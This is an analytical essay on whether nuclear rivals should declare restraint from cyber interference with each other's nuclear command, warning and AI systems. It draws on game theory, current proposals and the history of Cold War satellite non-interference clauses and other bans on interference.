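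Even an unanswered signal may help. Schelling imagines two parachutists. Before their plane gets into trouble, one remarks that if he ever had to meet someone below, he would head for the highest hill. The other may think this stupid, but once they have jumped and lost each other, he will probably go to the hill because it is the only meeting place either has mentioned. Similarly, a rival might at first scoff at a rule against entering nuclear command networks, but still turn to it in a crisis, when both sides badly needed a limit and had no time to negotiate another. All these signals use words, so they fall somewhere between tacit and declared restraint.

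Restraint might also survive without any signal if each government has its own reasons for it. A government that feared setting off a false alarm might value interfering alone at 2 instead of 5. It would then prefer restraint as long as its rival also held back, even if nobody could catch it interfering. With the other payoffs unchanged, restraint is worthwhile if the government thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back. This seems the most realistic basis for undeclared restraint, since it needs neither perfect detection nor a credible threat.

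Undeclared restraint still requires some confidence in the rival. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies an arms race in which each player almost certainly prefers that neither acquire new weapons, but will acquire them if it expects the other to. It shows that a small doubt about the other player can spiral into an arms race. Suppose 1% of governments would interfere whatever their rivals did. A very nervous government might interfere as a precaution against that 1%. Its rivals would then face a risk above 1%, so somewhat calmer governments would take the same precaution, and the fear could spread to governments that would much rather leave one another alone.

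Secret restraint does little to stop this spiral. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 70% chance that A interferes every year and, if A does, B has the same 10% chance of catching it each year. Restraint would become B's better choice only after nine years without finding an intruder, and B would probably have been interfering with A's systems in the meantime.

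## What would a declaration add, and what would it cost?

If a government announced that it would stay out of a rival's nuclear warning and command systems, the rival would hear of this restraint at once instead of having to infer it from years of finding no intruder. The rival might not believe the announcement, since it would not make intruders easier to catch. A declaration can clarify the rule and raise the penalty for breaking it, but it also has drawbacks, which depend partly on its form.

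### Four forms of declaration

| Form | What it commits a state to | What the state must do to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| One state's own statement | A promise in its own words, whatever the rival does | Issue a new statement, or let the next government ignore the old one |
| Parallel statements | A promise in its own words, usually on the understanding that the rival keeps a similar one | The same, though the rival will probably drop its promise too |
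| Joint political declaration | A single text that both governments have accepted, without legal force | Publicly reject words it agreed with the rival |
| Treaty | A legal duty to the other parties | Withdraw formally, usually after a period of notice |

A unilateral statement is the quickest to make because it needs no other state's consent. Parallel statements are nearly as easy, but two governments that write separate texts may promise different things, as the American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen talks suggest. A joint declaration requires them to agree on the same wording.

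Only a treaty clearly adds a legal penalty, because a state that breaks one must stop the violation and make reparation. The legal status of a unilateral promise is less certain. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether nuclear powers' existing promises not to use nuclear weapons against certain states bind them legally or only politically.

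Treaties are also the hardest to obtain. The United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one, and Crawford thinks a treaty on NC3 unlikely because states keep their command systems secret and have become reluctant to sign binding security agreements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) reflects a similar judgement. It makes nine proposals for the United States, Russia and China, of which six are politically binding measures for the near term and three are more ambitious treaties.

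### What the main proposals would ban

Danzig (2014), a former US navy secretary, made one of the earlier proposals in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*. According to *CNAS* (Marks, 2014), a summary for POLITICO Pro, Danzig wanted the United States, Russia and China to agree not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) gives his reasoning. Each nuclear power holds back because it expects retaliation, and one that believed it had disabled its opponent's forces with a cyberattack might no longer expect any. Scott Malcomson of the New America think tank revived the idea in 2018 and suggested that the three countries might eventually share intelligence about anyone else trying to steal or disable nuclear technology.

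Both press accounts of Danzig's proposal describe a ban on attacks and mention neither spying nor AI. Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how spying can lead to war if the system's owner mistakes it for an attack. A ban on attacks alone would not remove that risk.

The American–Chinese study by Perkovich and colleagues closes that gap. It explores a promise not to make any cyber intrusion into the core of the other country's NC3, even to gather intelligence. Each country could still watch the other's nuclear forces by other means, such as satellites. The study describes several versions, from the most to the least ambitious:

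- The two countries agree on a general description of the core, such as command posts, early-warning satellites and radars, and the links between them.
- Each country names some of its own systems and gives the other the list.
- Neither country names anything in advance. If one finds an intruder in a system it considers core, it tells the other, which must withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation.
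- The countries adopt any of these for peacetime only.

The Chinese participants generally welcomed such promises, while the American experts considered them inadvisable or impractical. A narrower promise about satellites, also raised in the study, might ban spoofing (sending false signals) but allow jamming. That distinction would suit machine learning well, since false data is harder to notice than a jammed link. None of the suggested promises mentions AI, though the study warns separately that careless use of AI in warning and command could cause unintended escalation.

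NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) proposes the broadest ban. It grew out of a Track II dialogue whose Russian members included a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, though participants did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. The United States and Russia would publicly promise not to attack, enter or spy on each other's nuclear weapons, warning systems and NC3, in peacetime and in periods of tension. The promise would also cover known suppliers and systems with both nuclear and conventional uses. Neither country would help anyone else interfere, and both would spare the nuclear enterprise of any state that complies with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is unclear how that condition applies to India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty. NTI lists tampering with machine-learning applications among the dangers but does not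 mention it in the ban.

Crawford proposes a non-binding code of 15 rules for NC3. The first six restate existing law, and the other nine recommend good practice. Two of the nine concern interference. Rule 11 would protect a nuclear state's high command and its national technical means, and Rule 12 would forbid attacks on NC3 as a reprisal or countermeasure, that is, in response to another state's actions. An unprovoked operation to corrupt a warning model in peacetime might fall outside both. Neither rule mentions spying. AI appears only in Rules 7 and 14, which keep humans in charge of a state's own launch decisions, so no rule specifically addresses interference with AI.

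| Proposal | Form | Attack | Spying by cyber means | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig, 2014 | Agreement among three powers | Banned | Press accounts do not mention it | Press accounts do not mention it |
| Perkovich and colleagues, 2021 | Formal commitment, in several versions | Banned in the core of NC3 | Banned in the core of NC3 | Named as a risk, not in the ban |
| NTI, 2023 | Public political commitments, which one state could begin alone | Banned | Banned | Named as a risk, not in the ban |
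| Crawford, 2026 | Non-binding code open to all states | Banned in some circumstances | Not mentioned | Only in rules on human control |

A ban on entering NC3 would protect an AI model that runs inside it, even if the ban didn't mention AI. It might not protect the model's training data, which a contractor could keep elsewhere. Of these proposals, NTI's covers that case best because it includes suppliers.

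Crawford models her code on the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, in which 144 states, including five with nuclear weapons, promise to give notice of ballistic missile launches and report each year on their missile policies. China has not joined. The Hague Code shows that nuclear powers will accept non-binding rules on sensitive weapons, but the comparison is limited because other countries can see an unannounced launch and may never detect a breach of a rule against hacking.

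### What a public promise adds

Two rivals can rely on a rule only if each knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

Suppose government A is the cautious government from the earlier game, which prefers restraint if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back. A has secretly ordered its agencies to stay out of B's systems. B's spies have read the order, so B is now willing to hold back too. But A thinks there is only a 40% chance that B knows of the order, and expects B to interfere as a precaution if it doesn't. A therefore puts the chance of B's restraint at no more than 40% and cancels the order, although both governments were willing to hold back. If A had announced the order, it could have been sure that B knew of it.

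B would still not know whether the announcement was true. A government that planned to interfere would make the same one, because it gains more from interfering when its rival holds back. Common knowledge of a promise helps two governments that both want restraint, but it does not reveal whether they do, so a declaration must also increase the penalty for lying.

A declaration can also settle what counts as a violation. Under a tacit rule, a government might sincerely believe that copying files was allowed and only damage was forbidden. Wording such as "no intrusion for any purpose" rules out that reading, but "no interference" may leave both governments with their original interpretations and feeling more betrayed when they discover the difference. The procedure that Perkovich and colleagues describe for reporting an intruder would help with doubtful cases, since the two governments would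 have to discuss each one as it arose.

A state must also make sure that the people who conduct its cyber operations keep its promise. NTI, like Acton, would let only those who can order the use of nuclear weapons approve the most dangerous operations. Perkovich and colleagues suggest the same rule for attacks on NC3 during a conflict. They add that senior leaders could accept responsibility for what their operators do, even when the leaders haven't expressly permitted it. Accepting responsibility would make it harder for a president to blame an overzealous agency.

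Governments could issue such orders in secret, as Perkovich and colleagues acknowledge about internal oversight in general. If the orders are public, outsiders can ask about them. An American senator could ask the head of an intelligence agency how it was carrying out a public pledge, and a later president could not quietly reverse the policy without breaking the pledge. This pressure would be weaker in countries where legislators and journalists cannot question the intelligence services.

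A declaration would also give other countries grounds for complaint. According to RAND, the United States has felt unable to respond vigorously to Russian and Chinese cyber operations partly because states accept espionage as normal and Washington does not want to restrict its own. If both rivals had publicly promised not to spy inside nuclear command networks, a victim could protest without condemning spying in general. Allies and neutral countries could join the protest, and they have good reason to, since a nuclear war would harm them too.

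How much this adds depends on how often a victim catches an intruder. Consider the more tempted government from the earlier game, which gains 2 by cheating once. In a crisis it gives the next period a weight of 0.76, so the collapse of restraint would cost it about 6.3 in today's terms. Let *L* be the additional loss it suffers if its rival catches it breaking a public promise, such as criticism from allies and less trust in its other agreements. If *q* is the chance that its rival catches it, and false alarms are ignored, restraint pays when

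*q*(6.3 + *L*) ≥ 2.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Additional loss needed to make restraint pay |
|---|---|
| 32% | None |
| 25% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 13.7 |
| 5% | 33.7 |

With a 25% chance of detection, a declaration could change the decision if the embarrassment was slightly smaller than the gain from cheating. With a 10% chance, the embarrassment would have to be almost seven times that gain. Public promises therefore work best alongside reasonably good detection. The victim may also choose not to complain, because by protesting publicly it would admit that its defences had failed and might reveal how it found the intruder.

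### What it costs, and how far the costs can be reduced

A government that listed its protected systems, such as the data centre that merges its missile warnings or the model that sorts them, would be identifying valuable targets for a rival. It can avoid this by using a general description such as "early-warning systems", which reveals nothing new to the rival. It could also keep the list secret, though Perkovich and colleagues point out that it would then have to accept that the rival might enter a protected system by accident without breaking the promise. Reporting intrusions as it finds them is safer still, since this identifies one system at a time, and only to a rival that may already be inside. But if that rival was not the intruder, the report would reveal the system to it.

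Any list of forbidden targets may also suggest that everything else is permitted. NTI responds that restraint towards nuclear systems does not make interference with non-nuclear ones acceptable. This statement would deny a government that excuse but might have little influence on a commander choosing targets in a war. Danzig's approach may help more, because he treats nuclear command as the most important part of a wider effort to discourage attacks on vital industries. The risk is greatest for systems just outside the boundary, such as an intelligence model that supplies NC3 but isn't part of it.

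The lack of verification is a more serious objection. NTI concedes that checking compliance with high confidence may be very difficult or even impossible. Nextgov cites researchers at West Point who say that hackers' skills are much harder to regulate than uranium or plutonium. A less scrupulous government would continue its operations and gain an advantage over one that kept its promise and called them off. The American experts in the study by Perkovich and colleagues doubted that China would keep such a promise, just as many American experts doubt its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

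The usual reply is that the honest government gives up little. This is persuasive for attacks, at least in peacetime, because corrupting a rival's warning model is dangerous even if the rival cheats. The sources disagree about spying. NTI argues that intelligence from inside these systems would probably not be decisive, so losing it would not seriously threaten either country's strategic calculations. Perkovich and colleagues call such intelligence highly valuable, especially if it gives early warning that an adversary is preparing a nuclear strike. Their view seems closer to how governments behave. An honest government may therefore give up something valuable by promising not to spy, and a declaration that ignored this would probably fail in the first serious crisis.

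Rivals or domestic opponents might also interpret announced restraint as weakness. Bracken gives this as one reason analysts avoid discussing attacks on communications, since many believe a country weakens deterrence by naming targets it would spare. Perkovich and colleagues expect leaders in both Washington and Beijing to worry about appearing weak. A joint declaration reduces the problem because neither government appears to be giving way alone.

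The two countries could also pair restraint with a warning. Perkovich and colleagues suggest, as an interim measure, that each declare that it would regard any attempt to interfere with the effective operation of its NC3 as a grave threat, and acknowledge that the other would see it the same way. This would not commit either country to restraint, but it would at least make it harder for either government to claim later that it had not understood the danger.

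Such a warning need not threaten nuclear retaliation, though the American posture review of 2018 did. NTI wants both countries to stop threatening a nuclear response to cyberattacks but allows a possible exception for attacks that severely damage nuclear command or warning systems. So some people who favour restraint would still keep the threat for the systems that a pledge would protect.

Finally, a pledge could weaken deterrence by removing Chinese leaders' doubt about whether their launch orders would get through. That doubt may make them more careful about starting a war. The American experts in the study assumed that China would start a conflict, and did not want to give up cyber operations that could limit its ability to escalate. Chinese officials also value ambiguity, because secrecy about their forces may help offset American advantages.

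But doubt can also make a state more dangerous. The Chinese experts said that American restraint would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and put its forces on higher alert. It is also hard to argue both that a pledge would be harmful because China would feel too safe and that it would be worthless because nobody could trust it. If nobody can check the pledge, Chinese leaders will continue to wonder whether their orders would get through, and the United States will keep much of whatever deterrent value that doubt has.

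### A public principle with private details

Two governments could avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing a short principle and settling the details in private. They might state publicly that neither will enter or tamper with the other's nuclear warning and command systems, including their AI models and training data. In private, they could discuss which kinds of system the principle covers, whom to call about an intruder and how quickly the other side must answer. Perkovich and colleagues allow for part of this, suggesting that top officials could convey the understanding about grave threats privately.

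The two governments can have common knowledge of a rule without publishing it. If their presidents agree on it in the same room, each knows that the other knows it. Publishing the principle extends that knowledge to legislators, allies and the many officials who will never see the private terms. Keeping the details private means that neither country has to publish its own weak points. It also lets them revise the terms when software changes, such as when a warning system gets a new model, without negotiating a new public text.

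If the rule is public but its definition is secret, third countries can't judge whether an intrusion broke it, so their complaints will carry weight only in obvious cases. A government could take advantage of this by claiming that a private exception covered what it had done. American allies might suspect that Washington had conceded more than it admitted. The private terms would also restrain cyber operators only if someone turned them into orders, and the secrecy around nuclear command and cyber operations makes that less likely.

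Private understandings are also easy to lose. A new president may inherit the public sentence but reject the details, or find that the other side remembers them differently. An agreed written record would help, but if it leaked, it would reveal the same weak points as a public list.

If the nuclear powers can't agree even on a general principle, they could start with a proposal that Kier and colleagues wrote for the arms control project Deep Cuts. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States would jointly acknowledge the risks that cyber operations create for nuclear forces. Pairs of countries would then hold talks, starting with how each assesses the risks of its own cyber operations. Officials would have to explain to one another how their countries approve such operations, though no country would have promised to leave the others' systems alone.

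## How did restraint towards reconnaissance satellites become a written rule?

The United States and the Soviet Union left each other's spy satellites alone for about a decade before they promised to do so in 1972. This is a rare example of rivals practising restraint tacitly and then writing it down. Later treaties repeated the promise. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

### From protest to toleration

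In May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union. That August, the United States flew its first successful photographic satellite mission, under the CORONA programme. Soviet missiles could not reach a satellite, so Moscow turned to international law and called satellite reconnaissance espionage. Washington compared it to observing a coast from the high seas, which is legal, according to *Surveillance from Space*, a 1963 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Donald Quarles, a deputy defence secretary, had even said that the United States would not object to Soviet surveillance satellites.

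The Soviet Union tried to have the UN outlaw spying by satellite. A Soviet draft from 1962 called it "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". Another, from spring 1963, would have let a country keep any spacecraft it found with spying equipment on board. Both drafts appear in *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee*, a report by Colonel F. Ned Hand, the Pentagon's representative at the UN talks. They contradict a claim in War on the Rocks that by 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had photographic satellites and neither significantly protested.

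The Soviet position softened later in 1963. *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* (Aftergood, 2015) reports that in July the head of the CIA, John McCone, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the agency had "good reproductions" of Soviet satellite pictures. It is unclear how the CIA could have obtained them, but the remark suggests that Moscow now had working spy satellites of its own to lose. That summer, two State Department officials, Cleveland and Meeker, advised Rusk in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs* to approach Moscow again about space law. They based their hopes on the nuclear test ban talks and Moscow's break with China, and did not mention Soviet satellites. In December, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration on space law that left out the Soviet clause on spying. The timing fits both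 the Soviet satellites and the diplomatic changes as explanations, and both may have contributed.

The Soviet bloc kept making the same argument after it dropped the clause. In 1964 and 1965, it proposed that countries be required to return astronauts and spacecraft only if their launch complied with the new declaration, which it interpreted as covering only peaceful uses. Hungary's delegate said it might be a delicate question whether an astronaut in distress was an envoy or "a punishable spy". Hand warned that if the United States accepted this wording, it would come close to admitting that the legality of its military flights was an open question. He did not consider a text an agreement if its parties disagreed about what it meant.

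Moscow therefore tolerated satellite reconnaissance while still condemning it. Both countries also developed anti-satellite weapons. The United States based nuclear-armed missiles for this purpose on Pacific islands in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union ran a series of anti-satellite tests in October 1970. Washington kept its satellites officially secret, although Moscow knew about them. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that some American officials wanted more openness because they thought it would remove the stigma of espionage from the satellites.

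### How the clause was negotiated

A declared rule became useful when the two governments began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. They planned to verify missile limits without inspectors on the ground, so each had to rely on its own satellites and other sensors. American analysts already trusted their satellites. *Arms control and satellites*, a history in The Space Review based on declassified documents, describes a 1968 intelligence report in which analysts stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. They were confident because CORONA satellites would have photographed any new complex.

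Secrecy was an obstacle because Congress and the public would not trust a treaty unless they could see that someone was checking compliance. In May 1969, NASA proposed using an openly acknowledged satellite system for this, so that the secret satellites could stay secret. The government did not adopt the idea, and both countries instead settled on the euphemism "national technical means", which let them protect satellites in a treaty without admitting that they had any.

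By the end of 1970, American officials were recording an implied understanding that neither country would interfere with the other's means of verification. They attributed this to a Soviet wish to protect Soviet satellites, which is the most direct evidence that self-interest lay behind the rule. That winter, the French press reported interference with an American satellite. The Soviet tests had probably contributed to the story, along with a rocket fault that had put a new American missile-warning satellite into the wrong orbit. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American spy satellites, had no sign that anything had happened to them. Although an implied understanding might have been enough for the negotiators, the reports made NATO allies worry that the agreement might lack a specific clause on non-interference.

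The last dispute was about whether spying from space was legal. The draft clause protected only means of verification used in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", and Moscow had argued for years that spying from space broke those principles. The Americans planned to add a statement that neither country would have to change its current practices. Soviet negotiators agreed not to respond, but on 2 February 1972 they said they would reply that the clause was adequate as it stood. American agencies disagreed about what to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both countries to affirm that current practices were legal, while the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement. An NRO officer, Major Harold Coyle, recorded speculation that without such a statement Moscow might challenge the satellites later.

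### What the two governments promised

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. In Article XII, each country promised to use its national technical means lawfully, "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party", and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The SALT I Interim Agreement (1972), which limited offensive missiles, contained the same three duties in Article V.

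The ABM Treaty also set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, whose tasks included questions of "unintended interference". A government that had disrupted a satellite by accident could explain itself there. In a letter to Nixon (1972), the State Department gave interference with an orbiting satellite being used to verify the treaty as an example of a breach. It also said that current operating practices would not have to change. The Joint Chiefs had wanted this assurance from Moscow, but it came in an internal American government letter.

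The wording left several matters open:

- **Which satellites counted.** Neither agreement defined national technical means or listed any. The same satellites did both verification and ordinary spying, so a rival could not safely treat one as unprotected. Missile-warning satellites were more doubtful, because they were of little use for checking the treaties. Even so, CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* credits the later version of the promise with giving both countries confidence that the other was not attacking their early-warning systems. The text better supports the narrow reading, though governments may have behaved as if the wide one were true.
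- **What interference meant.** The agreements did not mention jamming, dazzling a camera with a laser or flying close to another country's satellite. They also left both countries free to develop weapons for attacking satellites. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, treat the lack of a ban on testing such weapons as the main problem.
- **What applied outside verification.** The clause protected a satellite because it helped to check a treaty. It did not mention crises or war, when a government might care little about verification and a great deal about blinding its enemy. Either country could also leave the ABM Treaty with six months' notice.
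- **What counted as concealment.** Both countries could continue their existing construction practices, even if these happened to hide something.

### From SALT to the end of New START

Later arms control treaties also protected the satellites used to verify them, as Gleason (2020) notes. Article X of New START, the last in the series, repeated all three duties, according to World Politics Review. Each clause depended on the treaty around it:

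| Agreement | Signed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Its five-year term ended in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never entered into force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

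It is unclear whether any written prohibition survives. Gleason predicted that without New START there would be none "for the first time in 50 years" (Breaking Defense, *US Missile Warning Sats Fair Game If No New START*, 2019). But the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, writing before New START took effect, counted three other treaties that would still contain one. He thought Moscow might leave two of them, and the third was 37 years old and came up for renewal every five years. The third is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests. If it is still in force, it protects the means of checking that limit, so it would be a weak basis for protecting satellites that count missiles.

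New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes this as an offer to abide informally by the central limits, meaning the caps on weapons. Even if the United States had accepted, the arrangement might therefore not have covered interference with reconnaissance satellites.

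The Kremlin was also sceptical of unwritten arrangements. When asked about a report that negotiators had discussed observing the treaty informally for at least six months, its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). He was talking about weapons limits, but the remark suggests that Moscow might not have much trust in a purely tacit rule about AI either.

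Talks had produced no replacement treaty by late November. In August, a source told a Russian newspaper that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov then warned that American plans to put weapons in orbit endangered talks on a successor, according to Fenin's *Атомный разрыв* (2026). In mid-November, the American ambassador to NATO spoke of a treaty among all the nuclear powers, but only as a possibility, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). The Shenzhen declaration a few days later included a promise of dialogue on nuclear dangers but did not mention satellites. CFR lists a renewed promise of non-interference among the priorities for American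 negotiators, and FAS's *Inspections Without Inspectors* includes one in its proposed interim agreement.

Restraint may continue without the non-interference clause. CNA's *Strategic Stability in Outer Space After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2023) found that the taboo against physically attacking satellites endured even as the provisions on non-interference were disappearing. But the paper was published before New START expired, and it also listed cyberattacks on space infrastructure as a concern. CSIS's *A New Era* cites a 2025 American intelligence report that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites. Developing such a satellite would not by itself have broken the old clause, and the Soviet tests of 1970 would not clearly have broken it either.

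### Alleged breaches

The best-known story about laser dazzling dates from 1975, when intense infrared light affected American missile-warning satellites. The press suspected a Soviet laser, but the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, blamed fires along Soviet gas pipelines. If he was right, an accident had looked like an attack on the satellites that watch for a nuclear strike.

In the mid-1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* repeated press reports that the Soviet Union was jamming American satellites that monitored its missile tests. Unnamed intelligence experts considered the jamming deliberate because it coincided with the test flights. Deliberate jamming would have plainly breached the ban on interference, but the evidence is second-hand, and the foundation was using it to argue for an American anti-satellite weapon. The foundation also accused Moscow of encrypting the signals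 that missiles send to the ground during tests, but that concerns the ban on concealment.

American officials described the Russian satellite Kosmos-2576, launched in 2024, as a weapon. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks spacecraft, was highly sceptical. CEPA cites his view that the satellite resembled earlier Russian "inspector" satellites, which had followed American ones at a large distance without interfering with them.

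None of these cases is a confirmed breach. Both governments may have mostly kept their promise, or they may have complained in private to avoid revealing what their satellites could detect.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Washington and Moscow each had two reasons to leave the other's satellites alone. Either could retaliate in kind if its satellites were attacked, and each benefited when the other's satellites worked. An American photograph that showed no new Soviet missile silos, for example, made it easier for Washington to keep to the limits that Moscow wanted. AI in nuclear warning offers a similar common interest, since a false alarm from a Russian model could lead Russia to fire missiles at American cities. But this benefit is hard to see, because nothing happens when the model works and American officials learn nothing from it.

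The satellite rule also made a form of spying safer, whereas a full non-interference pledge for AI would prohibit one, and this difference affects which officials support each. In spring 1969, the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, a large new photographic satellite, to save money. It reversed the decision partly because CIA papers showed that the American proposals for SALT depended on HEXAGON's pictures. The people who ran the satellites learned from this that arms control could protect their budgets. Agencies that break into foreign networks would have no such reason to welcome a pledge that required them to stop.

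Interference with a satellite is also easier to notice than interference with an AI model. Other countries can track a satellite's orbit, and its operators can usually tell when it stops sending pictures or sends bad ones. When the French press reported interference in 1970, the NRO had no sign of it. The owner of a warning model would find a similar rumour much harder to dismiss, because a corrupted model can seem to work normally. Even when the effect on a satellite is obvious, its cause may be in doubt, as with the fires of 1975. The owner of an AI model might also be unsure whether there had been any effect.

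Arms controllers in the 1970s faced a similar problem when they used satellites to check compliance with the treaty. Satellites could easily detect a new missile-defence site, but would have struggled to show whether the Soviet Union had secretly improved an anti-aircraft missile so that it could shoot down ballistic missiles. The NRO also looked for a way to ban tests of missiles with several warheads without banning American satellites, which dropped their film to earth in several capsules. Colonel Lew Allen reported that no externally observable feature, such as weight or time of release, distinguished the two reliably enough for a verifiable ban. AI is also hard to verify, because the same computers can run a sound model one day and a corrupted one the next.

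The 1972 clause protected a function, verification, so neither government had to name its satellites or even admit to having them. A rule for AI systems could still borrow this drafting by protecting the function of nuclear warning. But each country could see the other's satellites, whereas an intruder might enter a protected data centre without knowing what it was. A body like the Standing Consultative Commission would be useful for dealing with such accidents.

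The old clause may have covered some AI. National technical means included equipment on the ground, so software that sorted satellite pictures to check compliance with New START arguably counted. If so, corrupting that software would have violated the treaty until it expired in February 2026. The case for protecting a model used only to detect missile launches would have been much weaker.

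## What happened to other written bans on interference?

The satellite clauses mostly lapsed with the treaties that contained them, but other written rules on interference never depended on a larger treaty. In 1971 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements that touch on warning systems and command networks. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they still exchange lists of those sites every January. Two promises about cyber operations, both made in 2015, have fared much worse.

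### Reporting signs of interference

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement on 30 September 1971. It requires each government to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". This applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between them.

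The agreement requires the victim of interference to notify the other side, but it doesn't forbid the interference itself. This makes sense given how an intrusion might lead to war. If Russian technicians found altered training data in a warning model during a crisis, Moscow would have to tell Washington before acting on its fears. Washington could then investigate, withdraw its software or offer an explanation. The wording doesn't depend on any particular technology, so it should cover an AI model inside a missile-warning system. The published texts on the new American–Chinese channel for AI incidents contain no comparable duty.

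Nobody can check whether a government has kept quiet about an intrusion. The owner of the affected system decides whether the signs are serious enough to report, and reporting them reveals to the suspected intruder what the owner has found. There appears to be no publicly known case of either government reporting interference under this clause. The clause might have applied in 1975, when intense infrared light affected American missile-warning satellites, but it is unclear whether Washington sent a notice.

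The agreement also required notice of some planned missile launches, and this part developed much further in the 1980s. In September 1987 the two governments signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), which set up an office in each capital to exchange messages. A further agreement in May 1988 required at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament Agreements* (2021), each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact.

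Launch notices have two advantages over reports of interference. Test launches happen regularly, so officials get used to sending the messages, and the other country can check by satellite whether a launch took place as announced. The centres could still carry a warning about an intruder, and a warning is less likely to look like an ultimatum if it comes from an office that sends messages routinely. Mehmood (2024) notes in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* that the United States and Russia already use the centres to communicate about cyber events.

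### Command networks near the other side's forces

The heads of the two armed forces signed an agreement on dangerous military activities in Moscow on 12 June 1989. It requires each country to take measures to prevent its forces from interfering with the other's command and control networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. It defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that carry signals and information for controlling forces. The full text is in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990).

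The conditions make this much narrower than a ban on interference with NC3. It applies only in peacetime, and only to forces operating near the other side's forces. An American ship that jammed the radios of a Soviet ship alongside it could violate the agreement, but a hacker who entered a Soviet warning centre from Maryland would probably fall outside it. The agreement wouldn't bind a civilian intelligence service at all, because such a service isn't part of the armed forces. The definition also fits a jammed link better than a corrupted model, because the model keeps running, and copying data wouldn't hamper anything.

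The complaint procedure is more useful as a model. Personnel who detect dangerous interference and think the other side is causing it may tell that side's personnel. If the other side finds that its activities are responsible, it must end them quickly. An annex provides radio frequencies and a standard phrase for these messages. Nobody has to prove or admit intent, so a commander who has jammed someone by accident can simply stop.

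The procedure relies on the accused to investigate itself. That can work for jamming because the victim soon notices whether its radios work again. With a corrupted model, the victim could receive an assurance and still not know whether the tampering had ended.

A Joint Military Commission was to meet at least once a year to consider compliance. Either country can leave with six months' notice, and the agreement preserves the right of self-defence. There is no well-known case of either side using the complaint procedure. This is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because the Cold War ended soon after it took effect in January 1990, removing much of the confrontation it was written for. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* suggests that American and Russian officials draw on this clause in talks on preventing cyber incidents. They would have to drop the condition about nearby forces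 and write a new definition of interference.

### India and Pakistan's nuclear sites

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan began to fear that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. In 1983 the head of Pakistan's nuclear programme warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to such an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. On 17 December 1985, the two countries' leaders, Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq, said at a joint press conference that neither country would target the other's nuclear sites. After three rounds of talks, the countries put this promise in a treaty, which they signed on 31 December 1988.

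The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces the treaty, which is about a page long, as *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988). Each country must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations and facilities. The ban covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and other places that hold nuclear material. That is broader than the protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which protect "nuclear electrical generating stations", as quoted in NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. But the ban doesn't cover a warning radar or command bunker that holds no nuclear material, so it leaves most of NC3 unprotected.

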